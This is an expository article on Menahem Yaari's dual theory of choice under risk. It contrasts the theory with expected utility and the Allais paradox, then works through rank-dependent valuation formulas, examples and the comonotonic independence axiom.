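# Yaari's Dual Theory of Choice under Risk

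## Risky prospects, expected utility and the Allais choices

The dual theory of choice under risk is a mathematical account of how a person ranks gambles, insurance policies, investments and other uncertain sums of money. The economist Menahem Yaari published it in 1987 as an alternative to expected utility theory, the standard account in economics. In expected utility theory, people are cautious about gambles because of how they value money, with a second million mattering less to them than the first. In the dual theory, every unit of money counts the same, and a cautious person gives extra weight to a gamble's bad outcomes. The theory is called dual because money and probability swap roles. Yaari reached it by changing one axiom of expected utility, and the change is hard to follow without knowing the original.

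### Prospects

A prospect is a random amount of money whose probabilities the person knows, such as the payout of a lottery ticket with published odds. A bet on an election doesn't qualify, because nobody knows the odds. The prospect X that pays 0 with probability 0.2, 50 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3 has a mean of 55.

Two functions describe X completely. The exceedance probability G(t) is the probability that X pays more than t. It equals 0.8 for t from 0 up to 50, then drops to 0.3 at 50 and to 0 at 100. If X is represented by a hundred equally likely tickets lined up from worst to best, the quantile function Q(u) is the payoff on the ticket a fraction u of the way along the line. The first twenty tickets pay 0, the next fifty pay 50 and the last thirty pay 100, so Q(0.1) = 0, Q(0.5) = 50 and Q(0.9) = 100.

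G and Q trace the same staircase, G from the money axis and Q from the probability axis, and the area under either one is the mean:

Area under G: 50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.3 = 55

Area under Q: 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 100 = 55

EconPort's *The Dual Theory*, a handbook page that restates Yaari's set-up, scales all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so nobody can lose more than their whole wealth and no prize exceeds a fixed maximum. The dual value of a prospect is the area under G after a weighting function has changed G's heights.

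### Expected utility

Under expected utility theory, a person has a utility function u, which assigns a number to each amount of money, and ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

U(X) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose u(x) = √x. Then U(X) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 7.07 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.54. The sure amount with the same utility is 6.54², or about 42.7. This is the person's certainty equivalent for X, the amount they judge exactly as good as the prospect. It is about 12 less than the mean.

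A risk-averse person prefers the mean of a prospect for sure to the prospect itself. In this theory such a preference can come from one place only, the curvature of u. If u is a straight line, U(X) is a straight-line function of the mean, and the person is indifferent between X and 55 for sure. Now offer a coin toss between 0 and 100 against a sure 50. The person prefers the sure 50 when

u(50) > ½u(0) + ½u(100), which rearranges to u(50) − u(0) > u(100) − u(50).

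The person therefore dislikes the coin toss exactly when the second 50 adds less utility than the first. If the person always prefers the mean of such a coin toss to the toss itself, u must be concave, meaning that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. The formula uses the probabilities unchanged, so they don't contribute to the dislike of risk.

The theory's main axiom concerns mixtures of prospects. To mix X half and half with a sure 100, toss a coin: heads, play X; tails, collect 100. The result is a prospect that pays 0 with probability 0.1, 50 with probability 0.25 and 100 with probability 0.65. Mixture independence is the condition that mixing two prospects with a third, in the same proportions, never changes their ranking. Write A ≿ B for "A is at least as good as B". For all prospects A, B and C, and every α strictly between 0 and 1,

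A ≿ B if and only if αA + (1 − α)C ≿ αB + (1 − α)C.

The argument for mixture independence is that C should not affect the choice, because the person gets C on tails whichever option they picked and faces A against B on heads. Expected utility satisfies the condition because the utility of a mixture of A and C is αU(A) + (1 − α)U(C), and the C term cancels when this is compared with the mixture of B and C. Conversely, a theorem shows that if a person can rank all prospects consistently, and the ranking is continuous and satisfies mixture independence, then they rank prospects by expected utility for some u. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first derived expected utility from axioms in the 1940s. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, works from this version of the theorem, which Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage published in 1952.

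### Allais's two problems

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample. *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (Allais, 1953) used prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs, but most later accounts use 1 million and 5 million. Problem 1 is a choice between A and B, and Problem 2 is a choice between C and D.

| Option | Chance of 5 million | Chance of 1 million | Chance of nothing | Mean (millions) |
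|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| C | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Many people choose A in Problem 1 and D in Problem 2. A million for certain looks too good to put at risk, whereas chances of 11 and 10 in a hundred look much alike, so the larger prize wins. No utility function allows this pair. With payoffs in millions:

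A over B: u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

D over C: 0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two conclusions contradict each other whatever u is. We can set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 without loss of generality, and both choices then depend only on whether u(5) is above or below 1.1. If it is below 1.1, the first million is worth more than ten times the next four together, and the person takes A and C. If it is above 1.1, they take B and D.

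The Allais choices violate mixture independence. Let L be a prospect that pays 5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Each of the four options is a mixture with weights 0.11 and 0.89, in that order: A mixes a million with a million, B mixes L with a million, C mixes a million with nothing, and D mixes L with nothing. Under mixture independence, the 0.89 part is irrelevant because both options in a problem share it. Both problems therefore reduce to a choice between a million and L, so anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. Economists call the reversal that occurs when the shared part changes from a million in Problem 1 to nothing in Problem 2 the common consequence effect.

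Mongin points out that this step also assumes the person treats a two-stage gamble as equal to the one-stage gamble with the same final odds. Someone who chooses A and D might be violating that assumption rather than mixture independence, and the choices alone don't show which. Most theorists conclude that mixture independence fails, partly because this makes alternative theories easier to build. Yaari did the same, and under the dual theory only the final odds of a prospect matter.

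### What Allais meant by them

Textbooks usually present the example as an experimental finding that refutes expected utility. Mongin traces this reading to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who reported their own versions of the problems in 1979, and argues that Allais had a different purpose. The 1953 article was about the rational man, as its title states. Allais had little reason to report that ordinary people violate expected utility, because its American defenders had largely conceded this at a conference in Paris in May 1952. Paul Samuelson told the meeting that as an account of "real men on our planet" the hypothesis was "rather insignificant", and defended it as a standard of rational choice.

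Allais therefore attacked the standard. In Mongin's reconstruction, his argument starts from a minimal definition of rationality under risk. A rational person has a consistent ranking, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefers a prospect to one that is at least as likely to exceed any given amount. Expected utility does not follow from these conditions. An opponent could object that this definition is as arbitrary as any list of axioms, and Mongin conjectures that Allais produced the two problems to answer this objection. The test is to find people whom everyone regards as rational and observe their choices. Allais claimed that very prudent people of this kind choose A and D.

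Allais also gave two reasons for choosing this way. The first is that certainty itself has value. In his Nobel lecture, *An Outline of My Main Contributions to Economic Science*, Allais (1988) called the example "paradoxical in appearance only" and attributed the choices to a preference for security near certainty. The second is that the chances within a prospect complement one another. An 11% chance of a million has a different value in A, where the other 89% also pays a million, than in C, where the other 89% pays nothing. This directly challenges the coin-toss argument for mixture independence, which depends on judging each branch of a gamble in isolation.

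Mongin argues that these reasons show that choosing A and D is not irrational, but not that other choices are. Allais sometimes wanted the stronger conclusion that they are. Mongin thinks this would require people who, on reflection, hold to general rules of conduct that leave A and D as the only acceptable pair. A few experimenters in the 1970s looked for such people, with mixed results. Paul Slovic and Tversky showed subjects written arguments and then let them choose again; 17 of 29 ended up with the Allais pair. When they had a new group rate the arguments before choosing, the ratings tended to favour Allais while the choices followed expected utility. Slovic and Tversky drew no conclusion, and the results do not seem to support one.

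### Yaari's two reasons

In *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, Yaari (1987) had a methodological and an empirical reason for wanting another theory. The methodological reason was that expected utility treats risk aversion and diminishing marginal utility as the same thing. Under expected utility, disliking the coin toss between 0 and 100 means getting less utility from the second 50 than from the first. Yaari thought risk aversion and diminishing marginal utility were "horses of different colors", because the first is an attitude to uncertainty and the second is an attitude to wealth. Losing a sheep, for example, hurts a poor farmer more than a rich one even when no gamble is involved. A firm that cares only about profit values every unit of profit equally, so under expected utility it should be indifferent to risk and have no reason of its own to pay extra for insurance.

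This premise is open to dispute. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) use a second good to measure the value of money. A person regards m units of money as worth f(m) units of the good, and having more of the good never changes how they rank money gambles. Alaoui and Penta prove that these properties and the usual axioms of expected utility imply that the utility of money is u(m) = g(f(m)), where g is either a straight line or an exponential curve with a single parameter. The function f measures what money is worth to the person, and the parameter measures how much they dislike risk as such. Two people can have the same f but different parameters, and someone who values every unit of money equally can still be risk-averse.

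The result is correct, and it shows that Yaari's description of attitudes to risk and wealth as "forever bonded together" under expected utility is too strong. But the two attitudes can be separated only when the person trades money against the yardstick good. Yaari considers only choices among money prospects, which reveal u but not the two attitudes separately, so his complaint still holds in that setting. The proposal also keeps mixture independence, so it cannot explain the Allais choices A and D.

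Yaari's empirical reason was that behaviour departs systematically from expected utility, as in these choices, and he cited Allais and Kahneman and Tversky. The evidence supports this. Mongin reports that 46 per cent of the answers to the two problems violated the theory in a questionnaire Allais circulated in 1952, though Allais hand-picked the respondents. Across five studies between 1968 and 1979, the rate ranged from 27 to 61 per cent. The highest figure comes from Kahneman and Tversky, who chose amounts to bring out the effect. They offered 2,400 shekels for sure against a 0.33 chance of 2,500, a 0.66 chance of 2,400 and a 0.01 chance of nothing. The direction of the violations matters more than their number, because carelessness alone would produce B with C about as often as A with D, and the two patterns are not equally common.

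Later researchers derived the common ratio effect from another of Allais's counterexamples. People choose between a prize x with probability p and a larger prize y with a smaller probability q, then choose again after both probabilities are scaled down by the same factor. With u(0) = 0, expected utility compares p·u(x) with q·u(y), so the common factor cancels and the choice should not change. Yet many people switch from the safer option to the larger prize, and in most studies they do so more often than in the common consequence problems. Machina's survey from the same period, *Choice Under Uncertainty*, described the theory of choice under uncertainty as one of the success stories of economics fifteen years earlier, but now a field in flux.

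Yaari expected the dual theory to predict better than expected utility in some areas and worse in others. It starts from a different way to combine prospects. The coin toss between X and a sure 100 gave 0, 50 or 100 with probabilities 0.1, 0.25 and 0.65. Someone who instead holds half of X and half of the sure 100 receives 50, 75 or 100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 77.5 both ways, but the worst payoff rises from 0 to 50. Yaari changed expected utility by requiring independence when people mix the payments of prospects, instead of when they mix the probabilities.

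## How to compute the value of a prospect

Together with some milder conditions on preferences, this requirement leads to a formula in which only the weighting function f varies from person to person. This function assigns each probability a number between 0 and 1. It never decreases, and f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, so impossible and certain events keep their probabilities. The dual value V is the area under the curve f(G(t)).

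The examples here mostly use f(p) = p², which makes the arithmetic easy. This function lowers every probability between 0 and 1, so a chance of 0.8 counts as 0.64 and a chance of 0.3 counts as 0.09.

### The procedure

If a prospect has a finite list of payoffs, V takes five steps.

1. Sort the payoffs from worst to best: x₁, x₂, …, xₙ.
2. For each payoff, find the probability of getting at least that much.
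3. Apply f to each of these probabilities.
4. Multiply each step up in payoff, xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁, by the weighted probability of getting at least xᵢ.
5. Add the products to the worst payoff.

As a formula, with the sum running from i = 2 to n:

V = x₁ + Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) · f(P(X ≥ xᵢ))

Take the prospect X from before, which pays 0, 50 or 100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Payoff | Step up | Chance of at least this much | After f(p) = p² | Contribution to V |
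|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 32 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 4.5 |

So V = 36.5, which is 18.5 below the mean of 55.

The worst payoff counts in full because the person is sure to get at least that. Each improvement on it comes only with some probability, and f sets how much that probability counts. With f(p) = p the procedure returns the mean, so any risk aversion must come from f. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the same formula with utilities in place of payoffs, which is a more general theory. It interprets f(p) as the weight a person gives to benefits that arrive only in the best fraction p of cases.

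The procedure also works when some payoffs are losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe a game in which you roll a die, receive the number in dollars if it is even and pay it if it is odd. The payoffs are −5, −3, −1, 2, 4 and 6, each with probability 1/6, and the mean is 0.50. With f(p) = p²,

V = −5 + 2(5/6)² + 2(4/6)² + 3(3/6)² + 2(2/6)² + 2(1/6)² = −1.69

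so this person would pay up to $1.69 to get out of playing. Tversky and Kahneman's own theory would give a different answer, because it ranks gains and losses separately, each outward from zero. The dual theory uses a single ranking from worst to best, and zero has no special role in it.

### Three forms of the same number

The table computes an area. Between 0 and 50 the curve f(G(t)) has height 0.64, and between 50 and 100 it has height 0.09, so the area under it consists of two rectangles of 32 and 4.5. (G(t) is the chance of *more than* t and the table uses the chance of *at least* xᵢ, but between neighbouring payoffs these agree: X pays more than 20 exactly when it pays at least 50.) For any prospect without losses,

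V = ∫ f(G(t)) dt, over all t from 0 upwards.

If losses are possible, start the integral at the worst payoff and add that payoff, as in the die game.

The second form is a weighted sum of the payoffs themselves. In the step formula for X, the payoff 50 occurs twice, in (50 − 0) × 0.64 and in (100 − 50) × 0.09. Collecting the terms gives it a weight of 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55. In general, the weight on a payoff is f of the chance of doing at least that well, minus f of the chance of doing strictly better. The weights for X are:

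| Payoff | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.09 − 0 = 0.09 |

V = 0 × 0.36 + 50 × 0.55 + 100 × 0.09 = 36.5

The weights add up to 1 because the intermediate terms cancel, leaving f(1) − f(0) = 1. A payoff's weight depends on both its rank and its probability. If the worst payoff had the 0.3 chance, its weight would be 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 instead of 0.09.

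The third form works with the quantile function Q, the payoff at each position u in the line of tickets from worst to best:

V = ∫ φ(u) Q(u) du, from u = 0 to u = 1, where φ(u) = f′(1 − u).

For f(p) = p², the quantile weight is φ(u) = 2(1 − u), which falls in a straight line from 2 at the worst ticket to 1 at the middle ticket and 0 at the best. The area under φ is 0.36 over the first twenty of X's hundred tickets (u from 0 to 0.2), 0.55 over the next fifty, and 0.09 over the last thirty. These areas are the weights in the table, so the weighted sum of the payoffs is again 36.5.

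Integration by parts connects the area form to the quantile form. Suppose first that Q rises smoothly. At the payoff t = Q(u), a fraction 1 − u of the tickets pay more, so G(t) = 1 − u. Changing the variable from t to u turns the area into

V = Q(0) + ∫ f(1 − u) Q′(u) du

where Q(0) is the stretch below the worst payoff, on which G = 1. Integration by parts moves the derivative from Q to f:

∫ f(1 − u) Q′(u) du = f(0)Q(1) − f(1)Q(0) + ∫ f′(1 − u) Q(u) du

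Since f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, the first two terms on the right reduce to −Q(0), which cancels the Q(0) in front and leaves the weighted sum of quantiles. *Dual Theory of Choice with Multivariate Risks* (Galichon and Henry, 2021) gives this derivation for payoffs between 0 and 1. X's quantile function is a step function, so it has no slope to integrate, but collecting the terms payoff by payoff, as above, is the same operation on a sum.

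The quantile form requires f to have a density, but the other two forms don't. Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, mentions a "super-pessimistic" person for whom f(p) = 0 whenever p is below 1. Steps above the worst payoff then add nothing, and V equals the worst payoff. All the weight is on a single point, so no function φ can represent it.

Papers differ in which probabilities they weight, so it helps to check each paper's convention. Many apply a function h to the probability of getting *at most* a given outcome and add up from the worst outcome. Wakker points out that the two conventions describe the same preferences when h(p) = 1 − f(1 − p). Our f(p) = p² becomes h(p) = 2p − p², so a convex f in one paper can represent the same attitude to risk as a concave h in another.

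### Power weighting and the lowest of several draws

V has a simple meaning when f is a power. For f(p) = p², V is the mean of the lower payoff from two independent plays of X. The lower payoff exceeds t only if both payoffs do, which has probability G(t)². Its mean is the area under this exceedance curve, which equals V.

In two independent draws of X, both pay at least 50 with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and both pay 100 with probability 0.3² = 0.09. The lower draw is therefore 0, 50 or 100 with probabilities 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09, which match the weights in the table. A person with f(p) = p² values one ticket for X at the average payment from the worse of two tickets.

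By the same reasoning, f(p) = pᵐ gives the expected lowest payoff in m draws. The value of X drops to 26.95 with three draws and to about 5.4 with ten, and it approaches the worst payoff as m grows. *The Geometry of Worst-Case Distributions* (2026) uses the quantile weight for the cube, 3(1 − u)², in a worked example. This weight is 3 for the worst ticket and 0.75 for the middle one.

The lowest-draw reading helps explain some rankings that look odd at first. Eeckhoudt, Laeven and Schlesinger (2017), in *Risk Apportionment*, compare two lotteries, here called J and K.

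- J pays 3 with probability 5/6 and 0 otherwise.
- K pays 1, 2 or 4 with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

Both have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1.25, so an expected-utility maximiser with a quadratic utility function is indifferent between them. With f(p) = p² their dual values are

V(J) = 3 × (5/6)² = 25/12, about 2.08

V(K) = 1 + 1 × (5/6)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 23/12, about 1.92

The person prefers J, although J can pay nothing and K always pays at least 1. Two draws of J both pay 3 about 69% of the time. Much of K's mean comes from the payoff of 4, but two draws of K both pay 4 only one time in nine.

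One can also value a prospect by the expected higher of two draws. The higher draw is at most t only if both draws are, so it exceeds t with probability 1 − (1 − G(t))², and the matching weighting function is f(p) = 2p − p². This gives X a value of 73.5. The lower and higher draws add up to the sum of the two draws, so their expected values, 36.5 and 73.5, average to the mean, 55. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2016), in *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, call the gap between the expected higher draw and the mean the *maxiance*, which is 18.5 for X. They show that the compensation a person wants for a small risk is roughly proportional to its maxiance under the dual theory and to its variance under expected utility.

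### Why the ranking has to come first

The most natural way to weight probabilities is to apply f to each payoff's own probability and add up f(pᵢ)·xᵢ. This is a mistake. Take an even chance of 100 or 101, with f(p) = p²:

0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25

The formula scores a sure 100 at f(1) × 100 = 100, far above its score for a prospect that never pays less than 100. The ranked procedure values that prospect at 100 + 1 × f(0.5) = 100.25.

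Wakker explains the error with a picture in which each payoff is a column, with the best payoff on the left. A column's height is the payoff and its width is the probability, so the total area is the mean. Transforming the probabilities makes the two columns 0.25 wide each. As the payoff of 101 falls toward 100, the total area is still about 50 at 100.01. At 100, the columns merge into one with probability 1 and width f(1) = 1, and the area jumps to 100, so lowering the payoff by the last cent doubles the score.

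If f enlarges probabilities, the jump goes the other way. With f(p) = √p, an even chance of 99 or 100 has a value of 0.707 × 199, or about 140.7, which is more than the value of a sure 100. Only a function with f(p + q) = f(p) + f(q) for all p and q avoids both jumps, and the only such weighting function is f(p) = p. Weighting each outcome's probability separately therefore violates first-order stochastic dominance for every f that changes the probabilities.

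The problem is partly that the weights don't add up to 1. Rescaling them so that they do fixes the example with 100 and 101, but not the general problem. Suppose one prospect offers an even chance of 0 or 100, and a second pays 0 half the time and otherwise 100 or 101 with equal probability. The second prospect is at least as good in every respect. But if each probability p gets weight p² and the weights are then rescaled, the second prospect scores 33.5 and the first scores 50. The ranked procedure gives the second 25.06 and the first 25.

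Wakker's repair is to transform widths the way expected utility transforms heights. Expected utility transforms the whole height of each column, measured from the floor, so Wakker transforms the whole distance from the left edge to the end of each column. For X the columns end at 0.3, 0.8 and 1. Applying p² moves these ends to 0.09, 0.64 and 1, which gives the columns widths of 0.09, 0.55 and 0.36. The total width stays at 1, and the area does not jump when two columns merge. Rotating and flipping the picture gives the graph of f(G(t)).

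Ranking the outcomes before applying f ensures that the value respects dominance. If one prospect is at least as likely as another to exceed any given amount, its G is at least as high everywhere. Since f never decreases, f(G) is also at least as high, so the area under it is at least as large.

A payoff's weight still changes abruptly when its rank changes. Suppose heads pays an amount a, tails pays 100, and f(p) = p². While a is above 100, each unit taken off a lowers V by 0.25. Once a falls below 100, it becomes the worst payoff, and each further unit lowers V by 0.75. V itself does not jump at a = 100. Wakker regards the abrupt change in weight as one of the theory's most serious intuitive problems.

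Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta published on transformed probabilities in 1948, and Wakker (2012), in *Heuristic arguments for probabilistic sensitivity and rank dependence*, says it took another thirty years to find a proper method. Kahneman and Tversky still weighted each outcome's own probability in their 1979 prospect theory, and assumed that people discard obviously dominated options before evaluating the rest. Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, introduced the ranked method for known probabilities, and Yaari developed it independently around the same time. Quiggin's theory also has a utility function, and the dual theory is the special case in which that function is a straight line. Some readers questioned Quiggin's mathematics, but Quiggin and Wakker (1994), in *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, showed that a minor change to the axioms makes the result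 correct.

Tversky and Kahneman adopted ranking in 1992 and credited Quiggin. But they noted that a theory which always respects dominance can't explain why people sometimes choose a dominated option when the problem's wording hides the dominance.

### V is an amount of money

A sure amount c has no steps above its worst payoff, so its dual value is c. X therefore has the same value as a sure 36.5, so 36.5 is its certainty equivalent. Under the dual theory, V is always the certainty equivalent, whereas an expected utility must first be converted back to money.

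V also moves with the payoffs in a simple way. Adding 100 to every payoff of X raises the worst payoff by 100 and changes neither the steps nor the probabilities, so V becomes 136.5. Doubling every payoff doubles the worst payoff and each step, so V becomes 73. In general, for any amount b and any positive a,

V(aX + b) = a·V(X) + b

*Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) contrasts the shift property with expected utility. Facing X alone, the person with u(x) = √x gives up about 12.3 of the mean to avoid the risk, but only about 2.1 when 100 is added to every payoff. The person with f(p) = p² gives up 18.5 in both cases, and would give up the same amount with a million in the bank. Expected utility allows the shift property when the utility function is exponential and the scaling property when it is a power or a logarithm. Only a linear utility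 function has both properties, and a person with that function is indifferent to risk.

The factor a has to be positive because a negative one reverses the ranking. Someone who has to pay out X, instead of receiving it, faces −100, −50 or 0 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. With f(p) = p²,

V(−X) = −100 + 50 × 0.7² + 50 × 0.2² = −73.5

The same person would therefore pay at most 36.5 to receive X and would want at least 73.5 to take on an obligation to pay X. The second figure is the expected value of the higher of two draws of X, because the higher draw is worse for someone who owes X.

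## How to check a preference against the axioms

The calculations so far used a known weighting function, but an economist who sees only a person's choices must find out whether any weighting function fits them. Yaari's theorem shows that, if payoffs lie in a fixed range, a person's ranking of prospects meets all four of his conditions exactly when some continuous, nondecreasing f reproduces it through V. This section uses the conditions as tests, and the next derives the formula from them.

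1. The person can compare any two prospects, and the comparisons are transitive: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
2. The ranking is continuous. If the person strictly prefers X to Y, they also strictly prefer every prospect close enough to X to every prospect close enough to Y.
3. The ranking respects first-order stochastic dominance. If X is at least as likely as Y to exceed every amount, then X ≿ Y, and the preference is strict if X is more likely to exceed some amounts.
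4. The ranking satisfies comonotonic independence. If no two of X, Y and Z ever move in opposite directions, then X ≿ Y implies αX + (1 − α)Z ≿ αY + (1 − α)Z for every α between 0 and 1.

In the fourth condition, αX + (1 − α)Z means holding a share α of X and a share 1 − α of Z. Expected utility satisfies the first three conditions whenever u is continuous and increasing, so only the fourth distinguishes it from the dual theory.

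We will test the preferences of two imaginary people. Dora follows the dual theory with f(p) = p², and Eugene maximises expected utility with u(x) = √x. Both value a coin toss between 0 and 100 at exactly 25, since 100 × 0.5² = 25 and (½ × 10)² = 25, so this valuation doesn't show which theory each person follows.

### The conditions that both theories share

Anyone who ranks prospects by giving each a single number passes the first test, which requires completeness and transitivity. Real people may fail it, and the usual check for transitivity is to offer three prospects in pairs and look for a cycle. Completeness is more doubtful, because a person may have no view about two very different gambles. *Yaari dual theory without the completeness axiom* extends the dual theory to rankings with such gaps, including second-order stochastic dominance, which ranks one prospect above another only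 when all risk-averse expected-utility maximisers would agree.

In Yaari's continuity axiom, the distance between two prospects is the area between their exceedance curves. A prospect that pays 100 with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise is very close to a sure 100, because the curves differ by 0.001 over a stretch of 100, an area of 0.1. The super-pessimistic person of the previous section, who values every prospect at its worst payoff, prefers a sure 100 to a sure 50. But they value the near-certain 100 at nothing, so they prefer the sure 50 to it, and would do so for any probability below 1. Their preferences therefore violate continuity, and their f is discontinuous, jumping from 0 to 1 at p = 1.

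Some rules that look reasonable violate dominance. Suppose an investor scores a prospect as its mean minus 0.01 times its variance. A free ticket with a 10% chance of 1,000 has a mean of 100 and a variance of 90,000, so it scores −800, and the investor would rather have no ticket, which scores 0. But the ticket dominates having no ticket, since it can only add to the investor's wealth, so this preference fits neither expected utility theory nor Yaari's dual theory.

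Dominance also implies law invariance, the requirement that only the probabilities of payoffs matter. Let X pay 100 if a fair coin lands heads and Y pay 100 if it lands tails. Neither is better in every state, but both have a 0.5 chance of exceeding any amount from 0 up to, but not including, 100. Each therefore weakly dominates the other, so X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X, and the person is indifferent. The same argument works for any two prospects with the same distribution.

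In Yaari's own list, as EconPort gives it, law invariance is a separate axiom called neutrality. Listing it separately is a choice of presentation. Galichon and Henry point out that if a person accepts neutrality, respecting dominance amounts to preferring a prospect that pays more in every state. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, keep law invariance separate from dominance because their decision maker also faces events with unknown probabilities. They require law invariance only for bets on events with known probabilities.

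A test of law invariance should count everything the person will receive. Suppose an umbrella seller earns 100 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, each with probability 0.5. Offered a choice between a ticket that pays 100 if it rains and one that pays 100 if it stays dry, the seller prefers the dry-day ticket. This preference is consistent with law invariance even though the two tickets have the same distribution, because the seller's total income is distributed differently under each. With the dry-day ticket the seller has 100 whatever the weather, and with the rainy-day ticket they have 200 or nothing.

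### When prospects are comonotonic

Two prospects X and Y are comonotonic if, for every pair of states s and s′,

(X(s) − X(s′)) × (Y(s) − Y(s′)) ≥ 0.

In words, no two states rank them oppositely. Suppose a wheel stops on red, amber or green, and three prospects pay as follows.

| State | M | N | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Amber | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Green | 100 | 30 | 30 |

M and N are comonotonic. From red to amber, M rises and N stays the same, so the product of their changes is zero, which is allowed. From amber to green, both rise. M and R are not comonotonic, because from amber to green M rises by 50 and R falls by 10. M and R still have a correlation of about 0.65 if the three colours are equally likely, so a positive correlation does not guarantee comonotonicity.

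With many states, comparing every pair takes a long time. Xu (2014), in *A New Characterization of Comonotonicity and its Application in Behavioral Finance*, lists several equivalent definitions, including a quicker one to check, that prospects are comonotonic when each is a nondecreasing function of their sum. The test is to add the payoffs in each state, sort the states by total, and see whether any prospect's payoff ever falls. M and R fail because, as their total rises from 10 to 90 to 130, R goes from 10 to 40 to 30. Each prospect must also pay the same amount in states with equal totals. The heads bet and the tails bet fail this condition, since they total 100 on both sides of the coin but each pays a different amount on heads than on tails. A share and an option to buy it at a fixed price are comonotonic, because the option is never worth less at expiry when the share price is higher.

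A sure amount is comonotonic with everything because it never changes, so the product is always zero. As a result, comonotonicity is not transitive. The heads bet and the tails bet are each comonotonic with a sure 50, but not with each other. Testing the fourth condition therefore requires checking all three pairs among X, Y and Z.

The condition can also be stated without mentioning states. This version lines up each prospect's tickets from worst to best, pairs them by position, and averages the two payoffs in each pair. The pairing makes the prospects comonotonic, and law invariance means that the person doesn't care about the relabelling. Yaari called independence for this kind of mixture "dual independence". For example, the prospect from the previous section, which pays 0, 50 or 100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, is worth 36.5 to Dora, and a coin toss between 0 and 100 is worth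 25. Their half-and-half mixture pays 0, 25, 75 or 100 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Dora values it at 25 × 0.64 + 50 × 0.25 + 25 × 0.09 = 30.75, halfway between 36.5 and 25.

### Why independence stops at comonotonic prospects

Requiring independence for all payoff mixtures would be simpler but too strong, as the two coin bets show. X pays 100 on heads, Y pays 100 on tails, and law invariance makes the person indifferent between them. Mixing X half and half with itself leaves X unchanged, but mixing Y half and half with X gives a sure 50. Unrestricted independence would therefore force the person to be indifferent between X and its mean, a sure 50.

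The argument extends to other prospects. Suppose a prospect pays 0, 50 or 150 on three equally likely states. Shifting each payoff one state along, and then once more, gives two more prospects with the same distribution. The person is indifferent among the three, so by unrestricted independence they are also indifferent between any one of them and the average of all three, which pays 66.67 in every state. The same steps work for any number of equally likely payoffs, and continuity extends the result to all other prospects, so the person values every prospect at its mean.

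The link fails because Y hedges X. Y pays exactly when X doesn't, so a risk-averse person has a good reason to prefer the mixture to either part. Comonotonic prospects can't hedge each other this way, because their good and bad states coincide.

*Anticomonotonicity for preference axioms* (Principi, Wakker and Wang, 2025) requires independence only for anticomonotonic prospects, instead of only for comonotonic ones. Two prospects are anticomonotonic when one is comonotonic with the negative of the other, so they never move in the same direction and hedging is at its strongest. The paper shows that this restricted condition implies full independence, although Principi, Wakker and Wang had expected it to lead to a rank-dependent model, as the comonotonic restriction does.

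Their argument is short if one works with values directly. Suppose V(X + Y) = V(X) + V(Y) for every anticomonotonic pair.

- X and −X are anticomonotonic and add up to zero, so V(−X) = −V(X).
- If X and Y are comonotonic, then X + Y and −Y are anticomonotonic, and they add up to X. So V(X) = V(X + Y) − V(Y), and V is additive for comonotonic pairs too.
- With finitely many numbered states, any prospect is the sum of one that rises along the numbering and one that falls. Two prospects split into four such pieces, and every two pieces are comonotonic or anticomonotonic, so V is additive for all pairs.

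If V is additive, never falls when payoffs rise, and values a sure amount at itself, then it is an expected value. Dora's values are not additive. Receiving the coin bet is worth 25 to her and owing it is worth −100 + 100 × 0.25 = −75, which sum to −50, but receiving and owing it at once is worth exactly 0. Principi and colleagues explain the contrast in terms of risk management. If the best possible hedges get no credit for diversification, then no combination of risks does, and the risk measure must be the mean. If only comonotonic risks are denied credit, a large class of measures remains possible, and these are mathematically the same as Yaari's dual values.

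The comonotonic restriction matters because any version of payoff independence that covers all anticomonotonic pairs implies risk neutrality, even if it leaves out every other pair.

### Comparing the two independence axioms

| | Mixture independence | Comonotonic independence |
|---|---|---|
| What the person ends up with | One prospect or the other, depending on chance | A share of both prospects |
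| What the mixture averages | Exceedance probabilities, amount by amount | Quantiles, position by position |
| Which prospects it covers | All | Only those that are pairwise comonotonic |
| What enters the value linearly | Probabilities | Payoffs |
| What is left to differ between people | The utility function u | The weighting function f |

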